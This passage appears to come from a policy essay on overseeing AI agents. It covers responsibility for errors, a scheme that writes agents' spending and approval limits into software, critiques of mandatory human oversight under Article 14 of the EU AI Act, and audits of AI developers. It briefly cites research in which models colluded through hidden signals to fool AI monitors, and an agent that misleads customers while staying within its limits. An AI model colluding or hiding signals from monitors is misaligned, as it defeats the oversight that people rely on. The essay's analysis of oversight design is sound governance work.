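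One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Their decisions made the accident worse, and early accounts blamed the operators more than the designers of the controls.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is less clear-cut. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked if she had been watching, so her role wasn't only to take the blame. But US investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that is common when people watch an automated system for hours.

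The finance manager could end up in the same position. If she approves hundreds of payments a day, the company will have her name on record for each one, even though she had no realistic chance of spotting a forgery. To avoid this, the company should give her a manageable workload and hold responsible whoever sets it.

### Writing the limits into the agent's operation

Blycha and colleagues distrust human supervisors because of the speed and volume of agents' work and because people tire. They distrust AI monitors because the monitors share the agents' weaknesses, and cite research in which models colluded through hidden signals. Monitoring also doesn't necessarily prevent the problems it identifies.

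Their alternative is for the responsible person to make most of her decisions in advance:

1. The company records the agent in a public register, which ties it to an identifiable person or company.
2. The responsible person approves a legal document that sets the agent's limits in a form software can apply.
3. Separate software checks each proposed action against those limits before it happens, and can allow it, refuse it or escalate it to her.
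4. If she approves an escalated action, the software carries out exactly that action and records her decision.

Suppose the finance manager allows payments of up to $5,000 to known accounts and requires her approval for anything else. An invoice for $4,200 arrives with new bank details, so the software sends it to her. If she approves it, the agent can't change the amount or the account afterwards. Blycha and colleagues compare her to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades are still the investor's decisions, even though they happen without her involvement.

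This is a more elaborate version of the fixed rules that worked in Anthropic's shop and Ratliff's company, and it is similarly weak against harms that nobody foresaw. Blycha and colleagues admit that an agent could stay under its spending limit and deal only with approved customers while misleading them about prices. They would have an AI system judge whether a message is misleading, so an AI would still supervise the cases that need judgement.

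Under the scheme, an AI component that learns from the responsible person's past decisions could tighten the agent's limits or escalate a case, but never loosen them. If the component fails, it can let through only what the written rules already allow. A firm could adopt this restriction without the rest of the scheme.

The people who give approval at the end of the process remain a weak point. Blycha and colleagues want each approval recorded with the approver's name, so that careless approvals can be traced. They concede that the design can't ensure the approver thinks carefully. The record would show who approved a payment, but not whether that person had enough time and information, so it could make the approver a more convenient person to blame.

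The scheme would also need governments to set up registers and other firms to join, because its benefits grow with the number of participants. Blycha and colleagues say simulations are under way to measure how much harm it would prevent, but give no results.

### Whether mandatory human oversight protects people

Ben Green challenged the assumption behind Article 14, that human oversight reduces harm, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies on how officials should supervise algorithms that help governments make decisions, and argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore give faulty algorithms a legitimacy they don't deserve, because having a person involved reassures the public without fixing the fault.

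Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency went ahead.

The studies of people who supervise AI agents mostly support Green's first criticism, though reviewers who knew the work well did much better than beginners. His second is harder to test, because his evidence covers how people perform as overseers but not what happens to the public when a government starts or stops requiring human oversight. A rule that made deployment slower and more expensive might prevent some harm by discouraging bad systems, even if the overseers caught few errors.

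In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a human overseer can serve purposes other than catching errors, such as explaining a decision, treating someone with dignity or slowing the process down, and that lawmakers should specify which they want. A rejected job applicant may well value an explanation from someone who can reconsider the decision. But that wouldn't show that the overseer reduces safety risks, which is one of the aims of Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

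In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts much of the concern that human overseers are unreliable, and proposes designing their jobs around distrust. Overseers would have to give reasons, serve limited terms and make some decisions collectively, and others would check their work. This is better than relying on one person, but it costs more, and several reviewers can still miss the same error.

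Article 14 requires more than a human in the loop, because it also covers what that person understands and can do. It still doesn't require evidence that the person catches errors. Green's first stage would add that requirement, and a firm could apply it voluntarily by testing its overseers with planted errors before it deploys an agent. The same test should apply to an AI supervisor, which can give a bad system as much undeserved legitimacy as a human supervisor can.

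### Outside checks on developers

A firm that buys an AI supervisor usually can't inspect how its developer trained or tested it. Some recent measures would have outsiders inspect this work. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. California's measure is a registry of AI auditors, which would make it easier to find out who the auditors are but wouldn't by itself make them competent or independent of the companies that pay them.

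An annual audit is also slow compared with model releases, which can be only months apart. By the time an audit appeared, customers could be using a model that the auditors had never seen.

Companies have made promises that could take effect sooner. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

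The same month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see things that don't appear in a published report, such as the gaps METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

Evaluators need more than access to be independent, as OpenAI's control over the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed. Embedded evaluators would be more independent if they could choose which records to examine and publish their conclusions without the company's approval. If the company only promised these rights voluntarily, it could later withdraw them.
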